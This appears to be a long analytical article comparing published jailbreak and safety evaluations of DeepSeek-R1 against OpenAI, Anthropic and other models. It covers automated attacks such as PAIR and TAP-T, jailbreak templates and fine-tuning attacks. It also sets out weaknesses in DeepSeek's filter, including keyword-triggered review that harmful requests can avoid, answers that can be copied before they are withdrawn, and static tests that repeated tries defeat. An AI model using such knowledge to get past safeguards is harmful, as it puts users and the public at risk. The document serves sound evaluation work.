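OpenAI had given the team early access to a test version of o3-mini. OpenAI's API rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests (44.8%) with a policy violation message, apparently before they reached the model, and the researchers counted all of these as safe. They acknowledged that they had in effect assessed OpenAI's whole system. The DeepSeek model was tested with no such filter in front of it.

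Even without the filter, o3-mini was probably safer than the distilled model, but the test can't show by how much. At most 695 requests seem to have reached o3-mini, and 15 unsafe answers out of 695 is 2.2%. To match the distilled model's total of 151, o3-mini would have had to give unsafe answers to another 136 of the 565 blocked requests. That is 24%, or about eleven times its rate on the requests that got through. This is possible, but the filter probably caught the more blatant requests, which should also be easier for a model to refuse.

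The researchers' earlier results with the same requests allow a better comparison, because the OpenAI models in that study had no such filter. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, had flagged 59 answers from GPT-4 and 79 from GPT-4o as unsafe. It flagged 161 from the distilled DeepSeek model, before any human review. By these counts, the distilled model gave two to three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4 or GPT-4o, rather than ten times as many. The older GPT-3.5 did worse than the distilled model.

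A direct comparison on the 695 requests that reached both models would be even better, and anyone could make one because the researchers have published their data.

### HarmBench with and without a jailbreak

Cisco's test had no baseline for direct requests. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) provided one for the full R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. The researchers, most of them at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, gave the model 200 HarmBench requests, first directly and then inside jailbreaks that R1 had written after seeing four examples. They used Meta's filter Llama Guard to judge the answers.

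| Model | Direct request | With jailbreak | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 42.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 62.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 72.5 points |

R1 was clearly worse than the two small Western models at refusing undisguised harmful requests, and it was also worse than V3, DeepSeek's general model. Under attack, the difference between R1 and the Western models disappeared. R1 had the lowest rate of the three, though by a margin that could easily be chance.

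These are probably the same 200 standard behaviours that Cisco drew its 50 from. If so, R1 would have complied with about 15 of Cisco's 50 when asked once, with no jailbreak. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different judges. Llama Guard flags unsafe text in general, whereas HarmBench's judge checks whether the answer carries out the requested task.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, by researchers at two Canadian universities, covers more attacks and uses HarmBench's own judge. Its conclusions are about "DeepSeek", but the models were distilled versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results for the largest of them and for two OpenAI models:

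| Attack | Distilled R1 32B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct request) | 40.0% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 36.7% | 22.3% | 47.8% |
| TAP-T (automated search) | 52.8% | 57.7% | 63.0% |

The models' ranking depended on the attack. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded about 16 times as often against the distilled model as against GPT-4 Turbo, but TAP-T succeeded slightly less often against the distilled model. Direct requests succeeded against the distilled model 40% of the time. Human-written jailbreaks barely raised that rate, and PAIR lowered it.

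FAR.AI also found that the gaps between models varied a lot from one jailbreak to the next. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tried 11 jailbreaks on the full R1, the distilled 70-billion-parameter version, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They called R1 "somewhat less robust" than the others overall. FAR.AI, which doesn't sell guardrails, used the mildest wording of any tester.

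Murphy and colleagues also read some of the answers and found that the strongest attacks could fool the judge. In one case, PAIR turned a question about getting amphetamines from a doctor into a vague one about a character in a story, but the judge still gave the answer a high score for harm.

In their main experiment, they attacked the models differently, by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. Afterwards the distilled R1 and all three closed models scored above 80% for harmfulness. The companies behind the closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, and their checks on the training data didn't stop the attack. An attacker willing to fine-tune a model would have gained little by choosing DeepSeek.

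### Why the percentages differ so widely

The table below lists the tests with usable rates. It leaves out KELA, Unit 42 and FAR.AI because they didn't publish an overall jailbreak rate for R1.

| Test | Model | Requests | Judge | Unsafe answers | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Jailbreaks, number not given | Not given | 45% | o1: about 4% |
| Holistic AI | R1 | 37 jailbreaks | Model, then people | 68% | o1: 0% |
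| Holistic AI | R1 | 200 direct, half of them harmless | Model, then people | 1% | o1: 2.5% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | R1 | 200 direct | Llama Guard | 30% | Llama 3.1 8B: 13.5% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | R1 | The same 200 with jailbreaks | Llama Guard | 72.5% | Llama 3.1 8B: 76% |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1 | 5,694 direct | GPT-4o | 48% | o3-mini: 30% |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Distilled 70B | 1,260 reworded | GPT-3.5, then people | 12% | o3-mini with filter: 1.2% |
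| *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* | Distilled 32B | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench's | 40% | GPT-4 Turbo: 9.7% |
| Bachwani | Distilled 8B | 885 jailbreaks | Qualys's model | 58% | None |

Jailbreaks explain part of the spread, but even in tests of R1 itself, the rates for direct requests alone run from 1% to 48%. The choice of requests is probably the main reason. The 48% comes from a test based on government regulations and company policies, so it includes many requests that are forbidden in some settings but not obviously dangerous. The judging was also strict, counting an answer as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the request. Even o3-mini failed 30% of the time on the same test.

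Holistic AI's low figure is harder to explain. Half of its 200 prompts were harmless, but even if both of R1's unsafe answers were to harmful prompts, the rate would be only 2%, compared with 30% in the Montreal test. Holistic AI didn't say how it accessed R1, and a filter on the host's side would have lowered the number of unsafe answers. The firm also kept the answers private, so nobody else can check whether its judges were more lenient.

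Some differences between the results come from what is counted in the total. Holistic AI's headline figure for R1 was 11% unsafe, or 27 of 237 answers, but the rate for jailbreaks alone was six times as high. About a quarter of HarmBench's text behaviours ask for copyrighted material, and the larger distilled models reproduced none of it. Excluding those behaviours would raise the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's HarmBench figure from 40% to about 53%.

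The results also depend on the number of tries. Cisco allowed up to 240 prompts per behaviour in the test that produced its 100% rate, while most of the tests in the table seem to have scored one answer to each prompt. A 72.5% rate from one jailbreak per request is therefore compatible with a 100% rate from a long search.

### Which results recur

The most consistent result is that R1 gave more harmful answers than OpenAI's reasoning models. Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Holistic AI and Zhou and colleagues all found this for R1 itself, using different prompts and judges, and Arrieta and colleagues found it for a distilled version. The tests weren't all independent, since two of Zhou's co-authors worked at Cisco's research arm. OpenAI's filters may have contributed to every one of these gaps, but some are so large that filters probably don't fully explain them. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, also reports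 that the model fell well behind others on HarmBench.

Old, well-known jailbreaks also worked on R1 in tests by KELA and Holistic AI, and Qualys had similar results with a distilled model. This weakness is more worrying than R1's failure against Cisco's automated search, because copying a prompt from a website takes no skill.

There's much less evidence that R1 was unusually weak against every kind of jailbreak. The Montreal researchers found it no easier to break than two small Western models, and Cisco's result didn't distinguish it from Llama-3.1-405B. The evidence that R1 was about ten times worse than OpenAI's models is also weak. Enkrypt AI's factor of 11 and Arrieta's factor of ten don't confirm each other, because the first is based on undisclosed prompts and the second compares a distilled model with a filtered service.

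The results conflict for chemical and biological weapons, probably the most serious category. In the Montreal test, R1 gave harmful answers to 46.4% of the plain requests, or 13 of 28. Enkrypt AI found a rate of 13%, but its category also included cybersecurity. The Canadian study of distilled models reported that they resisted every jailbreak in this area, yet its case studies mention a detailed plan for making a chemical. None of these tests had specialists check whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.

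## DeepSeek's own figures, with and without its filter

In jailbreak tests that DeepSeek itself published, 85.9% of R1's answers to harmful questions were unsafe without the company's filter, and 4.3% were unsafe with it. The unfiltered rate is worse than most of those outsiders found.

Cisco and the other early testers couldn't have known these figures, because the January 2025 preprint on R1 had no safety tests. DeepSeek first released them on 17 September 2025 in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper published in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added safety details in response to reviewers' comments. Security Boulevard covered the findings the same month in *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study*. DeepSeek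 later included the same safety report in a revised preprint as section D.3. At least part of the work came after the first outside tests, since DeepSeek copied some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025.

### The risk control system

After each round of conversation, DeepSeek's filter, the risk control system, compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, together with 11 written rules. V3 lists the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. Depending on the result, the system may withdraw the conversation.

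Some of the rules cover what a jailbreak tester would look for, such as help with weapons, drugs, hacking or self-harm. V3 must also check for role-play and other tricks, and must treat unsafe content as a violation even if it comes with a disclaimer. Other rules are much broader and forbid profanity, harsh criticism, predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes, advice on getting around network restrictions, and anything that conflicts with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The system can therefore withdraw many answers that HarmBench's judge would classify as harmless.

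The keyword step is a weak point because V3 reviews a conversation only if the user's message contains a listed word. A harmful request that avoids those words gets no review, however bad the answer is. DeepSeek published V3's instructions but not the keyword list. The review also comes after R1 has answered, so if the service displays text as the model writes it, a user could copy a harmful answer before it disappears.

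### R1's HarmBench scores

DeepSeek ran HarmBench on R1 and several other models. For each, it reported a safety score, meaning the share of answers that were not harmful, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the score.

| Model | With the developer's filter, if any | Without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 96.3% | 58.0% |
| R1, reasoning shown | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | Not measured |
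| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | Not measured |

DeepSeek tested the other companies' models with whatever filters those companies apply, and counted a filter's refusal as a safe answer. The first column therefore compares services, and R1 scores best. The other models have no scores comparable to R1's in the second column.

DeepSeek doesn't name any attack in this test, and the one example it gives is a plain request, so the requests were probably all direct. If so, R1's weights produced something harmful for 65% of them without any jailbreak.

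DeepSeek nevertheless concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models, based on its average score over six benchmarks, which was 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without. This average obscures how much R1's HarmBench score depended on the filter. R1 scored above 94% on each of the other five benchmarks, one of which is a multiple-choice test of social bias, and DeepSeek used the same five scores in both averages. Removing the filter therefore lowered the average by only nine points, although R1's HarmBench score fell by 54.

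Four of the six scores came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford University. HELM also includes HarmBench, but DeepSeek used its own run instead, which made the bare model look worse than HELM's did. HELM gave R1 47%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). That score almost certainly includes the reasoning, because the four other R1 scores on the same list match DeepSeek's row with the reasoning shown, not the row with it hidden.

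GPT-4o also did worse in DeepSeek's run, scoring 72.7% compared with 82.9% in the leaderboard's first release, described in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). R1 trailed GPT-4o by about 36 points in HELM's results and 38 in DeepSeek's. The similarity of these figures is good evidence that the gap is real and that DeepSeek didn't tilt the test in R1's favour.

The difference in level between HELM's and DeepSeek's scores probably comes from the judges. HELM averages the scores of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, whereas DeepSeek used only a later version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek said it had replaced HarmBench's own judge, a smaller model, because its results were unreliable, but didn't say how often it was wrong.

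Grok 4, a well-known model from the US company xAI, did worse than R1 on HELM. It scored 40% on HarmBench in the list that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025, while GPT-5 scored 98%.

### Whether the reasoning counts as an answer

When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning from the judge, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. For about 23% of the requests, R1 seems to have written something harmful while reasoning but then given a final answer that the judge accepted.

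Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their benchmarks. They also noticed that R1's reasoning usually determines whether it refuses. If the reasoning covers the risks and ends in a decision not to answer, the final answer is a refusal, but the reasoning may already contain some of the harmful details.

Anyone who runs R1's weights can read its reasoning, so the 35.0% score is the better measure of what the model reveals. The 58.0% score is the right one for comparing final answers with o1, whose score of 84.0% covers only final answers because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning from users. R1 trails o1 by 49 points on the first score and 26 points on the second, although o1 had its filter on in both comparisons.

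HELM's developers treated R1 with its reasoning hidden as a separate model. They added this version to HELM, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, and the files at Stanford NLP (2025) show that they had run it by 13 February.

The effect of hiding the reasoning depends heavily on the questions, so other testers' results can't simply be adjusted by 23 points. On the other five benchmarks, hiding it changed R1's score by about one point at most, and sometimes made the score slightly worse. DeepSeek, like Cisco, didn't say whether the judge read the reasoning, which makes the company's in-house tests harder to interpret.

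### The copyright explanation

DeepSeek says R1 scored low on HarmBench (35.0%) because it "performs poorly on questions related to intellectual property rights". It gives the example of a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 didn't refuse. If most of R1's failures were like this, the score would be much less worrying.

Testing this requires knowing how many of the prompts were about copyright. DeepSeek gives neither that number nor the total, but its scores suggest that the total was probably 300. All ten HarmBench percentages in its table, including two for V3, end in .0, .3 or .7, which is the pattern 300 prompts would produce, because each prompt would be worth a third of a point. If DeepSeek had used all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviours, GPT-4o could not have scored 72.7%, because the closest possible scores are 72.5% and 72.75%, which rounds to 72.8%.

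HarmBench has only 100 copyright behaviours. The best case for DeepSeek's explanation is that all 100 were among the 300 prompts and that R1 failed every one. The number of failures on the other 200 prompts would then be:

Reasoning shown: 65% of 300 = 195 failures, and 195 − 100 = 95, or 47.5% of 200

Reasoning hidden: 42% of 300 = 126 failures, and 126 − 100 = 26, or 13% of 200

With the reasoning shown, copyright can account for at most about half of R1's failures, and it can't explain the whole gap between R1 and the other models. o1 failed 48 of the 300 prompts. Even if none of those 48 was about copyright, o1 would have failed only 24% of the 200 prompts on other subjects, about half of R1's rate.

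Copyright is a more plausible explanation for the score with the reasoning hidden. In the best case, R1 would fail on only 13% of the other prompts, and copyright could explain the whole gap between R1 and each of the other companies' models.

But the best case is unlikely if DeepSeek scored the copyright prompts with HarmBench's check for the protected text, which models rarely fail. Mistral 7B failed it on only 7% of plain requests from Mazeika and colleagues, and the larger distilled R1 models never did, though the full R1 is much bigger and may have memorized more lyrics. DeepSeek may instead have used a stricter rule. It wrote that R1's answer counted as unsafe because R1 had failed to refuse, which suggests that any attempt at the lyrics counted as a failure, even if the words were wrong. In that case, the scoring rule accounts for some of the copyright failures.

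Tests without copyright requests give more direct evidence. Marjanović and colleagues used 200 HarmBench requests from six categories of harm, none of them copyright, and R1 gave harmful answers to 30% when asked directly. Cisco probably took its 50 behaviours only from the standard set, in which case copyright requests can't explain any of its 100% result.

### DeepSeek's own questions, with and without jailbreaks

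DeepSeek's staff also wrote their own test, with 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 topics. They translated these into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. The topics include cybercrime, drugs, religious discrimination, gambling and marriage ethics. Intellectual property is only part of one topic, so it can't have affected the results much.

GPT-4o classed each answer as safe, unsafe or rejected. A safe answer had to engage with the question and point out the risks. An answer was unsafe if it broke the standards, and rejected if it was a bare refusal or the filter withdrew it. DeepSeek checked a sample by hand and found that people agreed with GPT-4o more than 95% of the time.

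For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and joined them at random to the same questions.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, direct | Rejected, jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
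| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |

Unlike Cisco's test, this one also measured how models responded to harmful questions without a jailbreak. On these direct questions, the unfiltered R1's unsafe rate was three percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, a difference that could be due to chance. Jailbreaks raised R1's rate by 61 points, while no other company's model had an increase of more than 16. R1 had some protection against direct harmful questions, but ordinary jailbreak templates removed most of it.

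Most of R1's weakness under jailbreaks comes from the model itself. DeepSeek attributed the weakness of open models to the lack of a risk control system in copies that people run themselves. But Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek put in the same group, had about the same unsafe rate under jailbreaks as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's own V3 reached only 36.4% without the filter.

DeepSeek also wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true only of the filtered service, where 6.6% of the answers to direct questions in that category were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

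The filter removed about two thirds of the unsafe answers to direct questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. DeepSeek doesn't explain why the filter worked better against jailbreaks. One plausible reason is that jailbreak templates are often long and contain many words that would be on a keyword list. If so, the filter would be less effective against a short attack in ordinary language. DeepSeek wrote both the keyword list and the questions, which may have made the filter look better than it would on somebody else's test.

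The templates were fixed in advance and didn't change in response to refusals. A critic of the paper, writing in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, called the safety evaluation thorough but objected that all of it was static. A real attacker can keep trying. If each of 50 templates had an independent 4.3% chance of getting past the filter, at least one would succeed about 89% of the time, though the filter probably catches some questions every time. The 4.3% therefore isn't comparable with Cisco's 100%, which came from many tries per behaviour.

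The filter also blocks some acceptable answers. When DeepSeek switched it on, the share of safe answers to direct questions fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. All of those questions were about sensitive topics, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations. Such interruptions might not be rare, given how broad DeepSeek's rules are. DeepSeek acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar unsafe rate to the filtered R1 on direct questions while rejecting far fewer of them.

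DeepSeek then translated the questions into 50 languages, in full for common languages and in part for others. Here a safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. R1 got 74.2% of the possible points without the filter, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and 85.9% with it, close to Claude's 88.3%. Because a rejection earned nearly full marks, this scoring favours a strict filter. (It is a coincidence that R1's filtered score here, its unfiltered average over the six benchmarks and its unsafe rate under jailbreaks are all 85.9%.)

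### The weights and the service

In DeepSeek's own measurements, jailbreaks from the same collection worked about 20 times as often on R1's weights as on the filtered service. A jailbreak rate for "DeepSeek-R1" therefore means little unless the tester says which of the two was tested.

The filter can stop misuse through DeepSeek's own service, but a person who wants harmful answers can download the weights or find a host that adds no filter. DeepSeek recommended that developers who deploy R1 install a similar system, but the MIT licence doesn't require it.

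Holistic AI found that 68% of its jailbreaks worked on R1, far more than DeepSeek's figures suggest the filtered service would have allowed. Holistic AI therefore probably tested R1 without DeepSeek's filter, so the filter is unlikely to explain the very low rate the firm found on prompts without a jailbreak.

KELA's screenshots of jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own chat interface are harder to interpret. KELA gave no counts, so the screenshots could show some of the attacks that get past a filter with a 4.3% miss rate. Or KELA may have tested the service before it had the filter, since DeepSeek hasn't said when it introduced it. DeepSeek also hasn't said whether the filter covers the API as well as the app. FAR.AI's 100% success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the official API in 2026 suggests that any filter there was weak or absent.

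DeepSeek graded its own model and doesn't appear to have released the in-house questions or the jailbreak templates, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. This is a bigger problem for the filtered results than for the unfiltered ones. A company has little reason to exaggerate how easily its model can be jailbroken, although a bad unfiltered result does make the filter look more impressive. The unfiltered rate is also in line with outside tests, such as the 72.5% that Marjanović and colleagues found with a single jailbreak per request. The 4.3% filtered rate has no such independent support, because none of the firms and universities that tested R1 in early 2025 published a rate that was clearly for the filtered service.

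## The US government's jailbreak test

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Among the US models, only gpt-oss has weights that anyone can download, like DeepSeek's models.

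The evaluation also covered coding, mathematics, cost, censorship and agent hijacking. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Both figures appear in NIST's summary of the 69-page report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Most details below come from that summary and from press accounts, which omit parts of the method.

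NIST marked the summary as updated on 20 November 2025 without listing the changes. The update didn't change the jailbreak figures or wording, which match those in a copy that Mireles (2025) posted on 8 October in *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*.

### What the 94% covers

CAISI's requests covered areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. Some of the early 2025 tests counted failures on fairly mild requests, which is less of a concern with overtly malicious ones. But NIST's summary gives neither the number of requests nor any examples.

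The number of requests probably doesn't matter much for the main comparison. If each request got one answer, 16 is the smallest number that can produce a rate of 94% after rounding (15/16 = 93.75%). The exact 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 16 runs from about 70% to almost 100%, so even in a test that small, R1-0528's rate would be far too high to attribute to chance.

The summary is less informative about the original R1. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model". If that ranking applies to jailbreaks, R1 and V3.1 each responded to at least 94% of the requests, so all three models were within six points of one another. A jailbreak that works this well can't show whether DeepSeek's safety training improved between January and August.

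Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, instead gave ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. The DeepSeek range can't cover all three of its models, since R1-0528 was at 94%. It may cover only the other two, or only some kinds of request. The US range is consistent with an average of 8%, but it's unclear whether it reflects differences between models or between kinds of request.

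NIST's summary also doesn't name the jailbreak or explain why CAISI chose it. A well-known jailbreak is a realistic threat because anyone can copy it, but it's an uneven test because a developer can train a model to recognise it, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-3.5. The 8% therefore shows that the US models resisted this technique, but it's much weaker evidence about how they would have handled a different one.

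The summary doesn't give a rate for direct requests either. The best substitute is DeepSeek's own test of R1 without its filter, in which jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate from 25.2% to 85.9%. If R1-0528 behaved similarly, it would not have helped with most of the requests counted in CAISI's 94% without the jailbreak.

### Whether the 8% includes gpt-oss

A low rate for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, would show that open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's result, so it matters whether the US average includes it.

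NIST's jailbreak comparison probably included gpt-oss. For agent hijacking, NIST compared DeepSeek with "evaluated U.S. frontier models", by which CAISI meant GPT-5 and Opus 4. For jailbreaks, NIST used the broader term "U.S. reference models", which suggests a larger group.

GPT-5-mini may not have been part of the jailbreak test. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as the model CAISI used to compare costs. When CAISI reprinted its capability scores that December, in an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the only US models in the table were GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss.

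If the 8% is a simple average that includes gpt-oss, it limits how badly gpt-oss could have done:

Three models: 3 × 8% = 24%

Four models: 4 × 8% = 32%

gpt-oss could have reached these limits only if every other model in the average had refused everything. (Rounding could raise them by up to two points.)

If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the average doesn't reflect how gpt-oss did. But CAISI wrote in the report's overview of its security tests that DeepSeek's models, unlike the US frontier and open-weight models, helped with a majority of the malicious requests under the jailbreak. So gpt-oss helped with at most half of them, and probably far fewer. Either way, it did much better than R1-0528.

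### Filters on the US models

Ticong wrote that CAISI tested the models by running their weights locally instead of using their developers' APIs. This is plausible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but almost certainly wrong for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of those models, so CAISI must have tested them through some kind of hosted service.

It is unclear whether that service had its filters on in September 2025. CAISI can get access to versions without them. In its later evaluation of Kimi K3, for example, CAISI ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards disabled. These are protections around a model, separate from its own training to refuse. But that evaluation tested capability, which refusals make harder to measure. In its July 2026 jailbreak tests, CAISI left the US safeguards on. If it did the same in 2025, the comparison of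 94% with 8% is between DeepSeek's weights alone and US services with added safeguards.

A simple calculation shows how much work the filters would have had to do. Suppose a filter blocks a share *b* of the jailbroken requests, and the model behind it responds to a share *m* of the rest. The measured rate is then:

rate = (1 − b) × m

If a US model without its filter were as weak as R1-0528, *m* would be 0.94. Given the measured rate of 0.08, *b* would then be 1 − 0.08/0.94, or about 0.91, meaning the filter alone would have had to stop 91% of the requests.

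That is possible for some subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that API filters blocked most of the plain biological requests sent to several models before the model wrote anything. But those models were newer, and no jailbreak disguised the requests.

Filters are a poor explanation for gpt-oss's result, however. If CAISI ran the gpt-oss weights the way it ran DeepSeek's, neither model had a separate filter, and the difference came from the models themselves. Comparing gpt-oss with R1-0528 would then be the fairest comparison in the test, and the exact result for gpt-oss would be more useful than an average that probably combines it with closed models.

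### Hartford's objections

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of models built without the usual refusals, and so has a stake in how governments treat open models. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned US ones. The essay's technical objections are about what CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with and whether anyone can check the result.

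Hartford asked why CAISI hadn't tested Llama, Mistral or Falcon, and argued that testing them would have shown that weak safeguards are normal for open models. CAISI's evaluation did include another open model, gpt-oss. Hartford calls gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two versions, "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no test results and doesn't mention that CAISI included gpt-oss. CAISI and Hartford could both be right, because a model can resist one common technique and still fail against another that an experienced user would try next.

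A narrower version of the objection holds up better. OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that an open-weight model can resist a common jailbreak, but not that most of them do. Llama-3.1-405B did badly in Cisco's test, and in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded more than 30% of the time against Meta's Llama-4-Maverick but only 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2. However, the open Qwen2.5 was about as resistant as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own test.

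The choice of closed models matters too. All four US models came from two companies, with none from Google, Meta or xAI. Grok 4, from xAI, scored below R1 on Stanford's HarmBench leaderboard. If CAISI had added a model that responded to 90% of requests (an invented figure) to three that averaged 8%, the US average would have been 28.5%. R1-0528 would still have looked much worse than the average, but not worse than every US model. The result covers only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so NIST's heading, which refers to "U.S. models" in general, is too broad.

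Hartford also wanted a comparison with early US models, such as GPT-3 from 2020. This might have shown whether DeepSeek was just a few years behind on safety, but it wouldn't have helped a company choosing between models in September 2025. The release dates didn't make the main comparison unfair, since R1-0528 and Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and V3.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss that August.

The objection is stronger for the original R1, which was older than all four US models. But in DeepSeek's own test, o1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, resisted jailbreaks far better than the unfiltered R1, so age alone does not explain R1's weakness.

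Hartford complained of "secret benchmarks" that outsiders can't reproduce or verify. NIST confirmed that some of the 19 benchmarks were private but didn't identify them in its summary. The jailbreak requests were probably among them, since the public tests listed in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) included one for hijacking but none for jailbreaks.

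Such requests are best kept private because a developer who has the list can train a model to refuse exactly those prompts, and a published set of harmful biology questions could itself be a hazard. CAISI's later work suggests how much private tests can change a result. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks put its V4 Pro model roughly level with US models that were two months old. CAISI used a set that included unpublished tests and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Those tests measured capability, but a developer could tune a model to a public safety test in the same way.

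Hartford is still right that secrecy has a drawback. Outsiders can't check how harmful the requests were or whether the judge was too generous, though they can download R1's weights and run a similar test. The best support for CAISI's result comes from DeepSeek, which had reason to want a lower number but reported one nearly as high for R1, using different questions and jailbreaks. CAISI's 94% is for a newer version of R1, however, so neither figure directly confirms the other.

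In the essay, Hartford distinguishes between using DeepSeek's own app or API, running the weights locally, and using a copy hosted by another company, and he accuses NIST of blurring the three. His complaint is mostly about where users' data goes, but it also applies to jailbreaks, because NIST's summary doesn't specify which of the three the 94% figure is for.

If CAISI ran the weights itself, the figure applies to people who do the same or who use a host that adds no filter. It is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's app. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, R1 with the filter on gave fewer unsafe answers than o1. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that result, but if it's roughly right, a test of DeepSeek's service against US services could have found a small gap or none.

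Tom's Hardware also pointed out that DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp that same week, too late for CAISI to test. This doesn't affect the results for R1, but they may not carry over to later models. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, 9.6% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the finished V3.2, compared with 45.3% against V3.2-Speciale, a variant tuned for harder reasoning.

### How CAISI's scoring had changed by July 2026

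CAISI included no jailbreak results in its evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, but it did include them in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The full *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method, which clears up several questions that CAISI's 2025 headline left open.

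| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | Overtly malicious, in areas including biology and hacking | 30 malicious cyber requests, plus a separate biology set |
| Jailbreak | A common technique | The best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Headline measure | Share of requests the model responded to | Share of full compliance, and amount of relevant detail |
| Rate without a jailbreak | Not in NIST's summary | Reported alongside |
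| US models | Probably GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss | Closed models through APIs, with safeguards on |
| Chinese models | Probably bare weights | Bare weights on CAISI's servers |

The cyber requests included planning attacks, writing malicious code and getting past security software. Defenders also do many of these tasks, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Each request was a single message, so the test didn't cover jailbreaks that build up over a conversation.

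Choosing the best jailbreak for each model is fairer than using the same one for all of them. If OpenAI had trained its model against the most famous jailbreak, one of the other 29 might still work. This method is also closer to how attackers behave, since they will use whatever works on a given model.

The resulting figure still differs from Cisco's attack success rate. Let J(i, j) = 1 if jailbreak *j* works on request *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *n* be the number of requests.

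Best single jailbreak: maxⱼ (1 / n) Σᵢ J(i, j)

Any jailbreak that works: (1 / n) Σᵢ maxⱼ J(i, j)

CAISI measured the success rate of one jailbreak applied to every request. Cisco's per-behaviour rate is closer to the share of requests on which at least one of several jailbreaks works. The second measure is never lower than the first and is often much higher. If there are two jailbreaks and each works on a different half of the requests, the first measure gives 50% and the second gives 100%.

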